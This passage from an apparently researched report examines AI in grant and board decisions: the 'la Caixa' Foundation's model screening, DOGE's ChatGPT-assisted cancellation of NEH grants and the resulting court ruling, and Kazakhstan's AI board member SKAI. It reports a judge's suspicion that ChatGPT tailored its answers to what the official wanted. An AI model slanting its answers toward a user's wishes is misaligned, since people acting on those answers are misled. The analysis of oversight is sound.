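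The screening uses three language models, all much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. The foundation trained them on the full text of past proposals and reviewers' scores, leaving out personal details. Each model sorts a new proposal into one of three classes. In 2023, the bottom class was for scores below 5.54 and the top class for scores above 6.19. The software flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. In a 2022 trial with 546 proposals, at least one model put 216 of them in the bottom class, but all three did so for only 116.

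Two experts who have served on the program's earlier selection committees then read each flagged proposal and decide, without scoring it, whether they have a reasonable doubt about rejecting it. If either does, the proposal goes to full review with the rest. The developers also ran the models on each section alone and on the full text without that section, and used the results to chart which sections lowered the rating. A chart can show that the work plan lowered the rating, for example, but not what is wrong with the plan.

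### How many flags people reversed

In 2022 the foundation ran the screening alongside its normal process but did not act on the results. Every proposal the screening would have removed still got a full review, which avoided the selective labels problem that venture funds face. Of the 116 flagged proposals, the experts chose to keep 30 and agreed to remove 86. One of those 86 later won a grant. At a success rate of 5%, 86 proposals picked at random would have included about four winners, so the screening did better than chance.

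The experts also saw 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and dismissed one that later won funding. In live use, they would not have seen that proposal.

The foundation began acting on the flags in 2023. The table uses Carbonell Cortés and colleagues' counts for the first two rounds, the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* for 2024, and the foundation's results for 2025 and 2026. The number of flags in 2025 comes from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, an excerpt from a news story in *Nature*. The number of rescues that year is the number of flags minus the number of removals.

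| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Rescued | Removed | Share of flags reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 | 26% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 36% |
| 2024 | 580 | Unknown | Unknown | 41 | Unknown |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 38% |
| 2026 | 800 | Unknown | Unknown | 78 | Unknown |

Experts who reverse more than a third of the AI's flags are not just approving them automatically, but the override rate also depends on how their opinions are combined. If two experts each independently doubt one flag in five, they will reverse 36% of flags when one objection is enough, but would reverse only 4% if the foundation required both to object. An override rate therefore means little unless the organization also explains whose objection is enough to reverse a flag.

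The reversals also didn't change which projects won money in the first two rounds. Of the 65 proposals that the experts rescued, one reached the interviews and none won a grant. About 15% of all proposals reached the interviews, so 65 typical proposals would have produced about ten finalists. In the trial, the experts rescued 30 proposals with little chance and missed the one that won. By the program's own standards, the software was mostly right about the rescued proposals. But those standards come from reviewers much like the ones whose scores trained the models, so they can't show whether a rescued project would have produced good science.

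The screening saves time even with the human check. In 2025 the experts made 244 quick checks, and the foundation avoided at least 228 full reviews, since each proposal gets three or more. If a full review takes two hours and a check takes 20 minutes, the checks took about 81 hours and the avoided reviews would have taken at least 456.

### What the veto covers

The experts' veto is meaningful in most respects. They can read the application itself, and a single objection takes effect without anyone's approval. The foundation also tells them that discarding a good proposal is a much worse mistake than letting a weak one through. Amazon, by contrast, made managers justify each change to an order. The foundation also had a legal reason to build in the veto, because European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

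However, the veto applies only to proposals that the software flags. This does little harm to applicants, because the other proposals get a full human review. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the proposals reaching that review are still immature, which wastes reviewers' time but doesn't deprive any applicant of a grant. The experts don't appear to influence the thresholds or training data that determine which proposals they see. The foundation also uses AI to match proposals with reviewers, and a poor match could get a good proposal rejected. The foundation does not publish how often people change those matches.

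Applicants have less protection than the pilot's designers wanted. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues said their major concern was that applicants could not appeal, since the experts make only a superficial check and have an incentive to agree with the software. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2025 still did not allow appeals, but a rejection at this stage did not stop applicants from applying again.

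The foundation has since added a penalty for such a rejection. According to the "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026), researchers who led a proposal that failed the content screening in 2026 cannot lead one in the 2027 round, and the same will apply the following year. The foundation has a reason to discourage hasty applications, which rose by 62% between 2023 and 2026. But it previously imposed this penalty only on people who had scored badly in a full review, and it now does so after two quick checks.

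### The reviewers' objections

At a workshop the foundation held after the trial, the experts who had checked the flags worried that the models would learn the preferences of a fairly small group of past reviewers, including any bias about gender or native language. The foundation had found no evidence of systematic bias when it analyzed its past scores, and it was already working to diversify its pool of reviewers.

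Its published results allow a rough comparison by gender. In 2025 and 2026 together, 11.5% of proposals led by women dropped out at the eligibility stage, against 9.0% of those led by men. In 2024 the rate was lower for women, at 6.8% against 8.6%, though those figures include four proposals rejected for their format. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The foundation does not publish the flags by gender, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a lasting gap came from the software or from the experts.

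Retraining could make the models' biases harder to correct. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues explain that later versions will treat removed proposals as examples of the bottom class, even though nobody scored them. A proposal that the experts rescue gets real scores, which can correct the models. But if the experts wrongly agree to remove a good proposal, the next version will be more likely to flag others like it.

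This is a particular danger for unusual work. The foundation told the experts that the software might flag very innovative proposals because they did not resemble earlier ones, and that it was the experts' job to recognize their value. The experts replied that their guidelines should stress this much more. The trial supports their concern, since both winners they had dismissed differed greatly from the proposals that normally succeed in the program.

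Human panels have a similar weakness. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) imagine a researcher who wants to study AI-driven news in a language with few speakers. She has no dataset and no partner, while a rival studying an English-language system already has data and preliminary results. A panel can reasonably call the rival's project more feasible, but if panels always favor such projects, the lack of earlier research on the smaller language will keep it poorly studied. Software trained to detect immature proposals will probably apply this preference more consistently than people do.

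*Breaking the gatekeepers* (2025) argues instead that AI could weaken a funding system that favors senior scientists over younger scientists and new ideas. The foundation's models might help a little because they are not given names or institutions. But they learned what a good proposal looks like from the existing system.

Applicants may also start tailoring proposals to the models. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argued that a nonsensical proposal crafted to get past the software would still fail in peer review. That is less reassuring for proposals that are merely weak, because a chatbot can now give almost any proposal the vocabulary and structure of a past winner. If most applicants did this, the software would presumably flag fewer weak proposals and the reviewers' workload would rise again. There is no clear sign of this yet, as the share of proposals removed has moved between 7% and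 13% since 2023 without a steady trend.

The experts also thought that knowing the software had discarded a proposal would prejudice them, and they discussed not being told. The foundation replied that the experts would then have to review every proposal in full. It could instead mix some unflagged proposals in with the flagged ones without identifying them. This would be a stricter version of what it did in the trial. If the experts rejected many of the unflagged proposals too, the foundation would know that they were tired or deferring to the software. The reversal rate rose between 2022 and 2025, so there is no evidence so far that checking has become a formality, but without the number of flags for 2026, outsiders cannot tell whether the rise has continued.

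Several experts doubted that removing a few dozen proposals was worth the trouble, and someone suggested a lottery among those that pass the screening. The foundation rejected the lottery, partly because too many immature proposals remain after screening. It also considers the interviews essential because they change the ranking so much.

### How far human reviewers agree

That change in ranking can be read less favorably. In 2020, finalists moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the written reviews and the interviews. If someone had shuffled 12 proposals at random, the expected move would have been

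(12² − 1) / (3 × 12) ≈ 3.97 places.

The interviews therefore reordered the finalists almost as much as a random shuffle would have. Because finalists are all strong, small differences can change their rankings a lot, and an interview may well reveal things that a written proposal hides. But simple disagreement between two groups of judges would also produce this result.

Larger studies find weak agreement too. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models with human reviewers on 2,267 British applications. The scores of two human reviewers of the same application had a correlation of only 0.24, where 1 means that scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. By a standard formula, the average score of three reviewers would correlate at about 0.49 with the average of three others, and a funder would need about 13 reviewers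 per application to reach 0.8. The paper cites earlier research that found low agreement among reviewers of the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another study that found that panel discussion did not make reviews of medical proposals more reliable.

The best language model's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, nearly as high as the reviewers' correlation with one another. Its correlation with panel members was 0.14, much lower than the 0.38 among the members themselves. Panel members may agree more because they have seen the same information, such as the earlier reviews. Based on these figures, a model could more plausibly replace one of several reviewers than a panel, but the correlations do not measure who is better at finding important research.

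A model can be worse for applicants than a human reviewer with the same average accuracy. An applicant who was unlucky with human reviewers one year will probably get different ones the next, but a model is likely to mark the proposal down for the same reason again. Founders face a similar problem when many venture funds rely on one score.

Agreement on scores is also weak evidence that the reasoning behind them is sound. *SAGE* (2026) points out that a plausible score can rest on an arithmetic error or on evidence meant for another criterion. The system it describes breaks a funder's criteria into 228 small questions and drafts a review with evidence for each answer, so that an expert can reject a claim or change a score.

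### What other funders allow

Under *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), the European Research Council, a major public funder, forbids its reviewers to use AI to judge a proposal's merit or to summarize it in place of reading it, even with a model that runs privately on their own computer. Reviewers may use AI to polish their language or look up a topic, but may not upload any part of a proposal to an online tool. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that the NIH and the Australian Research Council have banned generative AI from peer review.

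Other funders, including national agencies in China, Canada and Norway, use AI to choose reviewers rather than proposals. According to the consultancy Technopolis Group, the Swiss National Science Foundation uses machine learning to match reviewers to proposals and analyze their reports, but not to decide on merit. Technopolis also cites evidence from an Indian program that automated screening can exclude promising proposals. In its view, the decisive choices in a competitive call often concern proposals in the middle of the ranking. The "la Caixa" Foundation applies its software to the bottom of the ranking, where mistakes should be rarer.

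The foundation's approach to AI varies by program. Its guidelines for a newer healthcare call in 2026 describe no AI screening of content and forbid reviewers to write their comments with AI, though an AI tool checks the finished reports for inconsistencies. The lack of screening may be because a new call has no past reviews for a model to learn from. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues had already found too little consistent data to extend the screening to the foundation's innovation program.

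*Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and Wu, 2025), a handbook from the Research on Research Institute, includes the foundation among its case studies. According to its summary of the handbook, the institute developed the guidance with 13 funders on three continents to help them assess AI tools and fit them into their procedures.

Stanford Impact Labs has tried keeping human judgments independent of AI for longer. According to Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, the lab ran its selection as usual and showed decision makers the AI reports only when they were about to settle the final shortlist. It found that the reports matched many of its own assessments and included points about borderline proposals that reviewers had missed. These are the lab's own findings, and they do not establish that the final choices were better.

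Pressure to automate is strong in Britain. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved. Together, those changes would cut a success rate of 30% to about 8%. Reviewers are also scarce. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports, citing a personal communication, that experts decline nine in ten of UKRI's review requests.

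AI-written applications may be part of the cause, but two researchers quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* say it is not yet possible to pinpoint their effect. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, also points to tighter budgets. UKRI has given researchers studying AI in peer review access to data on up to 2,000 proposals, and in September 2026 it announced changes to speed up its decisions.

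That same month, a network that UKRI supports went much further than the "la Caixa" Foundation. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that the network, CRANE, had used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person had seen them. Academics protested, and within two weeks CRANE had agreed to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). CRANE's process had included no human check on rejections, so its applicants got a second look only because of public pressure. The "la Caixa" Foundation's process includes that check, but its 2025 rules gave applicants no way to challenge the result.

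## Humanities grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million in total, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had already awarded. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that January to cut federal spending, used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel. Grantees challenged the decision in court, and Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in their favor on May 7, 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

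The lawsuit brought out spreadsheets, emails, the prompt, sworn testimony, and other evidence of a kind that companies seldom publish about their own funding decisions. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, with no mention of keyword searches or AI in any of them. In December 2025 McMahon ordered a wider search, which turned up about 3,700 more.

These documents changed the case. In July 2025, before she had seen them, McMahon found that the grantees had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE acted without authority. Ten months later, she wrote that the record allowed no conclusion except that it had. The public record on Sanofi's drug committee is about as thin as the one McMahon had in July 2025, so outsiders can't expect to learn from it who really decides.

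Even the court may not have seen all the evidence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that the plaintiffs accused three officials of doing government business on the messaging app Signal without preserving the messages. One of them, the NEH's acting chairman Michael McDonald, testified that he had set his messages to delete automatically after a few days.

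### How the NEH normally awards and ends grants

A panel of outside experts normally reviews an application to the NEH first, and then the agency's staff make a recommendation. The application next goes to the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the chair and 26 private citizens appointed by the president. The chair makes the final decision but, except for some small grants, must wait a reasonable time for the council's advice.

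Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official who has twice been acting chair, testified that chairs have followed that advice more than 90% of the time because they trust the expert panels. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the chair has formal authority and the earlier reviewers have much of the real authority. The NEH therefore delegated heavily long before anyone there used AI, but it did so to several groups of people who knew the field and could object separately.

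The agency very rarely cancelled grants. Wolfson could recall only a couple of cases in his roughly two decades there, and in those the grantee had broken the terms of the award.

### How DOGE chose the grants

In January 2025 the president ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology." NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 high, medium, low or "N/A" (not applicable) for its connection to these subjects. McDonald testified that the purpose was to find grants that might be terminated, so the agency's own employees had started this search before DOGE arrived.

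Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first met the NEH's leaders on March 12. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government before that year or had experience with humanities grants. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal," "equality" and "gay," and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants." On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years and suggested that the government could presumably recover the unspent money.

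The next day Wolfson sent them the staff ratings. Fox searched the grants that staff had rated N/A for more that DOGE could cancel. There were 1,162 of them, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a court filing by the grantees' side. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

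The words "at all" made a yes likely, since most work in the humanities deals with some group's history or culture. For example, ChatGPT answered yes for a grant to write a history of how the plastics industry pressed city officials to rewrite building codes. Its answer summarized the lobbying and added "#DEI" without explaining how the project related to DEI. It also answered yes for a grant to restore a house in Albany, New York, from the Dutch colonial period, on the grounds that the project celebrated Dutch colonial architecture and culture.

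McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had tailored its answers to fit. This is possible, but the broad wording of the prompt alone could explain the results. Rerunning the same descriptions with a prompt that defined DEI and omitted "at all" would have shown how much the wording mattered. This would have taken little effort, but nobody appears to have done it.

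Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale." He called them an "intermediary step," but the government could not name any grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for flagging it. Reading all 1,162 answers at ten seconds each would have taken a little over three hours. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not read any of the grant applications. Reading all 1,162 applications at half an hour each would have taken one person more than 14 weeks of full-time work, and DOGE finished the review in three weeks.

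### How much depended on ChatGPT's answers

The combined list of "DEI" grants contained 1,057 entries, some flagged by NEH staff and the rest by ChatGPT. Fox and Cavanaugh then reviewed about 400 more grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, and cancelled most of those too. If these 400 were the N/A grants for which ChatGPT had answered no, the numbers are roughly as follows.

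| Grants from the Biden years | Approximate number | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by NEH staff | 300 | None |
| Rated N/A by staff but flagged by ChatGPT | 760 | None |
| Flagged by neither | 400 | About 40 |

No flagged grant survived because Cavanaugh and Fox did not allow anything related to DEI on the list of grants to keep. Being flagged by ChatGPT therefore reduced a grant's chance of survival from about one in ten to zero, though most unflagged grants were cancelled too. The few grants that DOGE spared were mostly for archives, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

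This pattern doesn't look like automation bias. Officials who trusted ChatGPT too much would have accepted its answers whether yes or no, but Fox and Cavanaugh accepted every yes and cancelled about nine in ten of the grants that received a no. A no meant only that a grant was unrelated to DEI, so cancelling it did not strictly contradict ChatGPT. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, they presumed the unflagged grants were wasteful unless a project fitted the administration's priorities. The same filing quotes a text message from Wolfson telling McDonald that DOGE had cut grants "having nothing to do with DEI," to which McDonald replied with a thumbs-up.

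Nobody with knowledge of the field could reverse ChatGPT's flags, as the "la Caixa" Foundation's experts can with its software's.

### The acting chairman's objection

As acting chairman, McDonald held the legal authority over the grants. On March 31 Fox emailed him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer that he "remain on our side." Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

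McDonald replied the next day that where the stated rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling it and DOGE should let it continue. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, he also described the projects that staff had rated N/A as "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI." But he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision." Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation.

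According to the filing, McDonald and Wolfson could propose saving a grant only if it did not relate to DEI, and only if it concerned the American Revolution or cancelling it would reflect badly on the administration.

McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he testified that he did not consider AI appropriate for choosing which grants to cancel. The plaintiffs' lawyers showed him some of the rationales, including one for a project to digitize old books with movable flaps, which ChatGPT had flagged for "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts." McDonald said that this rationale mischaracterized the grant.

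DOGE sent most of the notices on April 2. Its staff wrote them, typed McDonald's name at the bottom with his permission, and sent them from an email address outside the NEH's system. The notices gave every grantee much the same general reasons, such as that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, and did not include ChatGPT's rationales. The NEH's chief information officer told one grantee that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening."

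McDonald nevertheless testified that he had been "the final decider." McMahon didn't believe this, partly because McDonald could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. Other organizations could use the same test by asking the person who signs a list of funding decisions to explain several picked at random. If that person can't, someone or something else probably made the decisions.

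Unlike the Amazon managers who stopped overriding the software, McDonald objected in writing and gave a reason, but it made almost no difference. Knowing about ChatGPT would have strengthened his argument but probably wouldn't have changed the result. He could also have refused to let DOGE use his name. Fox's email suggests that the cancellations would have gone ahead anyway, though the notices would not even have appeared to come from the official with the power to send them.

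### Why the cancellations were unlawful

The government argued that the cancellations lawfully carried out the president's orders and that McDonald had made the decisions. McMahon rejected both arguments and ruled against the government on three grounds.

DOGE had no authority over the grants. Congress gave the NEH's chair the power to award them and specified what could happen to a grantee who failed to meet a grant's purposes, but gave DOGE no role in either. The president's own orders made DOGE's teams advisers to the heads of agencies, and in a separate case about access to DOGE's records, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory." McMahon held that a president cannot use an executive order to grant a power that Congress has withheld. On this ground, the cancellations would have been unlawful even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application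 carefully without using ChatGPT.

McMahon also held that the cancellations violated the right to free speech. NEH grants pay for private scholars and institutions to express their own ideas, and she ruled that the government cannot withdraw such support because it dislikes the viewpoint. The government can still choose its own message, and Congress can decide to fund some activities and not others. McMahon treated DEI as a viewpoint, roughly that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is wrong. Congress had told the NEH to support work that reflects the country's diversity.

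This holding did not depend on whether ChatGPT had classified a grant correctly, because the officials acted on the viewpoint they thought the grant expressed. A better model would probably have left the Albany house off the list, but it would have identified the disfavored viewpoints more efficiently. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon also found that the government had discriminated against grantees for their perceived connection to the Biden administration.

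Other judges may not accept the free-speech argument. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that in November 2026, appeals judges in a case about a different program questioned whether cuts to an Illinois nonprofit's education grants amounted to viewpoint discrimination. The ruling on DOGE's lack of authority does not depend on how courts resolve that case.

The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the ruling, DOGE classified grants by race, sex, religion, ethnicity and similar characteristics without a rational connection to any legitimate purpose. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes McMahon's finding that DOGE "blatantly used" these characteristics. For example,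 Fox testified that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust was inherently related to DEI because it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices.

The American Council of Learned Societies argued that ChatGPT never flagged a grant for involving a majority group. The Albany house is nearly an exception, since ChatGPT cited the culture of Dutch colonists. Fox's search terms are clearer evidence because he chose them himself. According to the same filing, they included "gay" and "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of color) but not "heterosexual" or "white."

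### Why ChatGPT's answers counted as the government's own

The government suggested that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument." DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers without meaningful review. She compared the government to a lawyer who blames AI for fictitious cases in a brief. Courts have punished lawyers for filing such briefs.

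If she had accepted the argument, an agency could have escaped constitutional limits by asking a chatbot an unlawful question instead of asking an employee. Her reasoning should also cover software from an outside supplier, since an agency would still have chosen it and acted on its results. But proving a violation could be much harder. Fox's prompt stated in plain English what he was looking for. If an agency had instead bought a model that scored each grant based on thousands of past decisions, the plaintiffs might have had no such statement to show the judge.

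None of the three holdings prohibits an agency from using AI. An NEH chair who had ChatGPT summarize grantees' progress reports, checked the summaries and applied Congress's criteria would not face these objections. McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn federal agencies' arbitrary decisions. The ruling therefore leaves open how much checking and reasoning an official must add to an AI system's answer when the official has the authority to decide and the criterion is lawful. Far more agencies are likely to face that question than to repeat what DOGE did.

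These limits apply to governments. A chief executive who transfers control of a budget from a committee to a chatbot usually breaks no constitutional rule, although company directors have their own legal duties.

### Whether the grantees got their money

In July 2025 McMahon temporarily suspended the cancellations and barred the NEH from giving the money to anyone else. But the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, reported in its *Industry & Advocacy News* late that year that the NEH refused to release further funds to the grantees while the lawsuit continued. The May 2026 ruling made the ban permanent and ordered the government to rescind the cancellations.

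The government appealed on July 6, 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On August 5 McMahon ordered that 2.5% of the grant money be set aside for the plaintiffs' possible legal fees. Their lawyers had asked for 15%, but she noted that every dollar withheld would be unavailable for the work the NEH had approved. The order suggests she expected payments to go out, but there appears to be no published count of how many grantees have been paid.

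McMahon had not ordered the NEH to pay the grants directly, because she believed in 2025 that only a different court, which hears claims for money against the government, could do so. Other grantees face the same difficulty. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that in August an appeals court ruled against a freeze on thousands of environmental and infrastructure grants but said that agencies can't be forced to pay them. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear a similar dispute over grants to University of California researchers, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*.

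The final ruling came thirteen months after the cancellations, longer than many of the grants were meant to last. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade, had a $60,000 grant for the year starting in May 2025. By her account, the NEH required her to take that year off from her university job. Even if she eventually receives all the money, she can't get that year back, so cancelling a grant can be partly irreversible even when the law provides a remedy.

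### Whether AI displaced human judgment

In one reading of the case, a chatbot replaced human judgment. For some 760 grants, the only specific reason on file was a sentence ChatGPT wrote from a short description, and nobody checked whether it made sense. The expert panels had spent far longer on the same projects. Fox also could not say what definition of DEI the model applied, so he did not fully understand his own method.

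The evidence much better supports the other reading, that officials used AI to take authority from other people. Fox compiled his list of "Craziest Grants" before he sent the N/A grants to ChatGPT. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate." When ChatGPT found no connection to DEI, DOGE usually cancelled the grant anyway, and when McDonald objected, two people overruled him. Fox and Cavanaugh could have changed the prompt or ignored the answers at any time, and the money moved as they intended.

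AI still made that shift easier. NEH staff had found nothing objectionable in the N/A grants. Without ChatGPT, Fox would have had to persuade them to reconsider or write more than a thousand reasons himself. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE generally moved fast to stop government employees from "dragging their feet." An official who can get plausible reasons from a tool on request needs less help from people who might refuse, which slightly weakens the safeguard that Kulveit and colleagues consider most important.

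This effect was probably modest at the NEH. Fox could have cancelled many of the same grants with his keyword list, and the notices did not use ChatGPT's reasons. DOGE's political backing and its control of the final list mattered more.

ChatGPT would have had more influence over a smaller cut. If DOGE had wanted to cancel only the N/A grants that related to DEI, the same prompt, with the same missing definition, would have determined which 400 or so projects survived. Fox would have been no better able to explain the choice than McDonald was.

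## An AI system on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund

In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of directors of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The fund presented SKAI as an independent member with a vote. SKAI has formal authority, but there is no public evidence that it decides anything. Michael McDonald likewise held legal authority over grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities, while other people made the decisions.

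### The fund and its digital director

Samruk-Kazyna holds the state's stakes in companies such as the oil and gas producer KazMunayGas, the airline Air Astana and the national railway. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) puts the fund's size at $96 billion. The government is the only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs the board. The board decides on large borrowings and on buying or selling stakes of 10% or more in other companies. In spring 2026 it reviewed 64 investment projects worth 38.6 trillion tenge, or roughly $84 billion at recent exchange rates.

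Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, as a "digital independent member" of the board. SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh large language model, and runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that Kazakhstan created the model with the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee and his company 01.ai. SKAI analyzes regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents from the fund's history. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, said that "technology and people are starting to make decisions together."

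SKAI first took part in a meeting in October 2025, when the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) gives the most detailed public description of anything SKAI has done. Board members asked about the efficiency of projects, and Zhakupov answered. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75%, from 411 billion tenge to 721 billion, and predicted that they would far exceed the plan for the year.

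Management could have presented these favorable figures itself. A skeptical director might have asked what the extra purchases cost, or why the number of producers had fallen from 516 to 497. The same account lists only 414 contracts with those 516 producers in 2024, compared with 7,227 in 2025. That looks like a mistake, and readers can't tell whether it came from SKAI or from whoever wrote up the meeting.

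SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of 2025, according to the chapter *Board of Directors and its Committees* in Samruk-Kazyna's annual report. The government's account of the board's meeting on the first quarter of 2026 does not mention SKAI.

### What one vote can change

The board decides by simple majority. From April 2026 it consisted of SKAI and seven people: the prime minister, an aide to the president, the fund's chief executive and four independent directors. If the four independent directors opposed a proposal that the other three people supported, it would fail by four votes to three without SKAI on the board. If SKAI voted for it, the result would be a tie. Kazakhstan's company law lets a company's charter give the chairman the deciding vote in a tie. If the fund's charter does so, the prime minister, as chairman, could pass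 the proposal over the objections of every human independent director.

SKAI's vote could also block a proposal that only the four independent directors support, because a majority of eight is five. The fund presented SKAI's vote as independent, but the vote could weaken the independent directors if it usually matched management's.

Such close votes are probably rare. If each of the seven people independently supported 95% of proposals, they would split four to three in about 0.4% of votes. The board considered 79 issues in 2025, so at that rate a split like this would happen about once every three years. Disagreements tend to cluster on contentious proposals, so close votes would be somewhat more common than this.

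The fund should have the records to show whether SKAI's vote has ever changed a decision. Kazakhstan's company law, *On joint stock companies*, requires the minutes of in-person board meetings to record how each member voted. After an absentee vote, in which members send in ballots without meeting, they must all receive copies of the ballots. The annual report lists each member's attendance but not individual votes or dissents, and there is no public example of a decision that would have gone the other way without SKAI.

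Several details suggest that the role is largely symbolic. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its reporting for 2025, lists eight members and four independent directors. Both this document and the fund's website list SKAI only as a member. Yet the fund had told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI was an independent director, according to Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025). SKAI also sits on neither of the board's two remaining committees. One of them, the audit committee, met 20 times in 2025 to examine matters such as the accounts and the fund's risks.

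HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft document for listing the national railway's shares in Hong Kong, describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis." IT specialists told Fergana News that the appointment was "a publicity stunt," though one thought a system trained on well-structured data could produce useful results.

Even if its vote is symbolic, SKAI may influence decisions. In 2025 the board held 16 of its 21 meetings by absentee vote. Directors who vote from documents without discussing them may rely heavily on a summary. According to the annual report, the board used AI to process information and prepare recommendations. If directors follow those recommendations, SKAI could have real authority as an adviser, just as Sanofi's agent may, though it has no vote.

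### Who controls SKAI

The government can elect and remove directors, including SKAI. The fund uploaded the board's documents to the system, and the supercomputer belongs to a company that the board oversees. Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, told Fergana News that people would write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders would never learn what the prompts were. The fund has not named the people who write the prompts, choose the documents or approve updates.

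Independent directors are supposed to check management. If management's technicians maintain SKAI, the people it is meant to check can influence its vote. For example, an instruction to give more weight to domestic suppliers could change its vote on a foreign contract. Human independent directors also depend on management for information and on the government for their seats, but they can consult outside experts, draw on their experience at other companies, and resign publicly if pressured.

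Replacing a human director also leaves a public record. When the government removed Kanat Sharlapaev, an aide to the president, the day before it elected SKAI, the stock exchange KASE published the notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). Changing SKAI's prompt or model version could affect its votes as much as replacing a person would, but the public would probably never know.

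SKAI may also recommend more decisions like those the board approved in the past, because the fund trained it on the board's documents, according to the government. This is a concern because, according to Fergana News, critics have long accused the fund of opaque procurement and of appointing unqualified people to senior posts, and the president ordered a review of it in January 2022. It would be less of a problem if SKAI only looked up old decisions instead of learning from them.

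Samruk-Kazyna also plans AI assistants for its staff in seven areas, including procurement, risk management and investments, and wants to combine them into a single assistant with the same name, SKAI. If staff prepare an investment proposal with the same model and data that the board's SKAI uses to review it, the review is likely to repeat any mistakes in the proposal.

One part of the system, a platform the fund tested in 2025, could strengthen oversight by collecting production figures from several of the fund's companies in near real time. Directors with access to those figures could check what management tells them, whether or not any software has a vote. The fund could also let the audit committee control SKAI's instructions and record every change to them, so that the human independent directors would know why SKAI's advice had changed.

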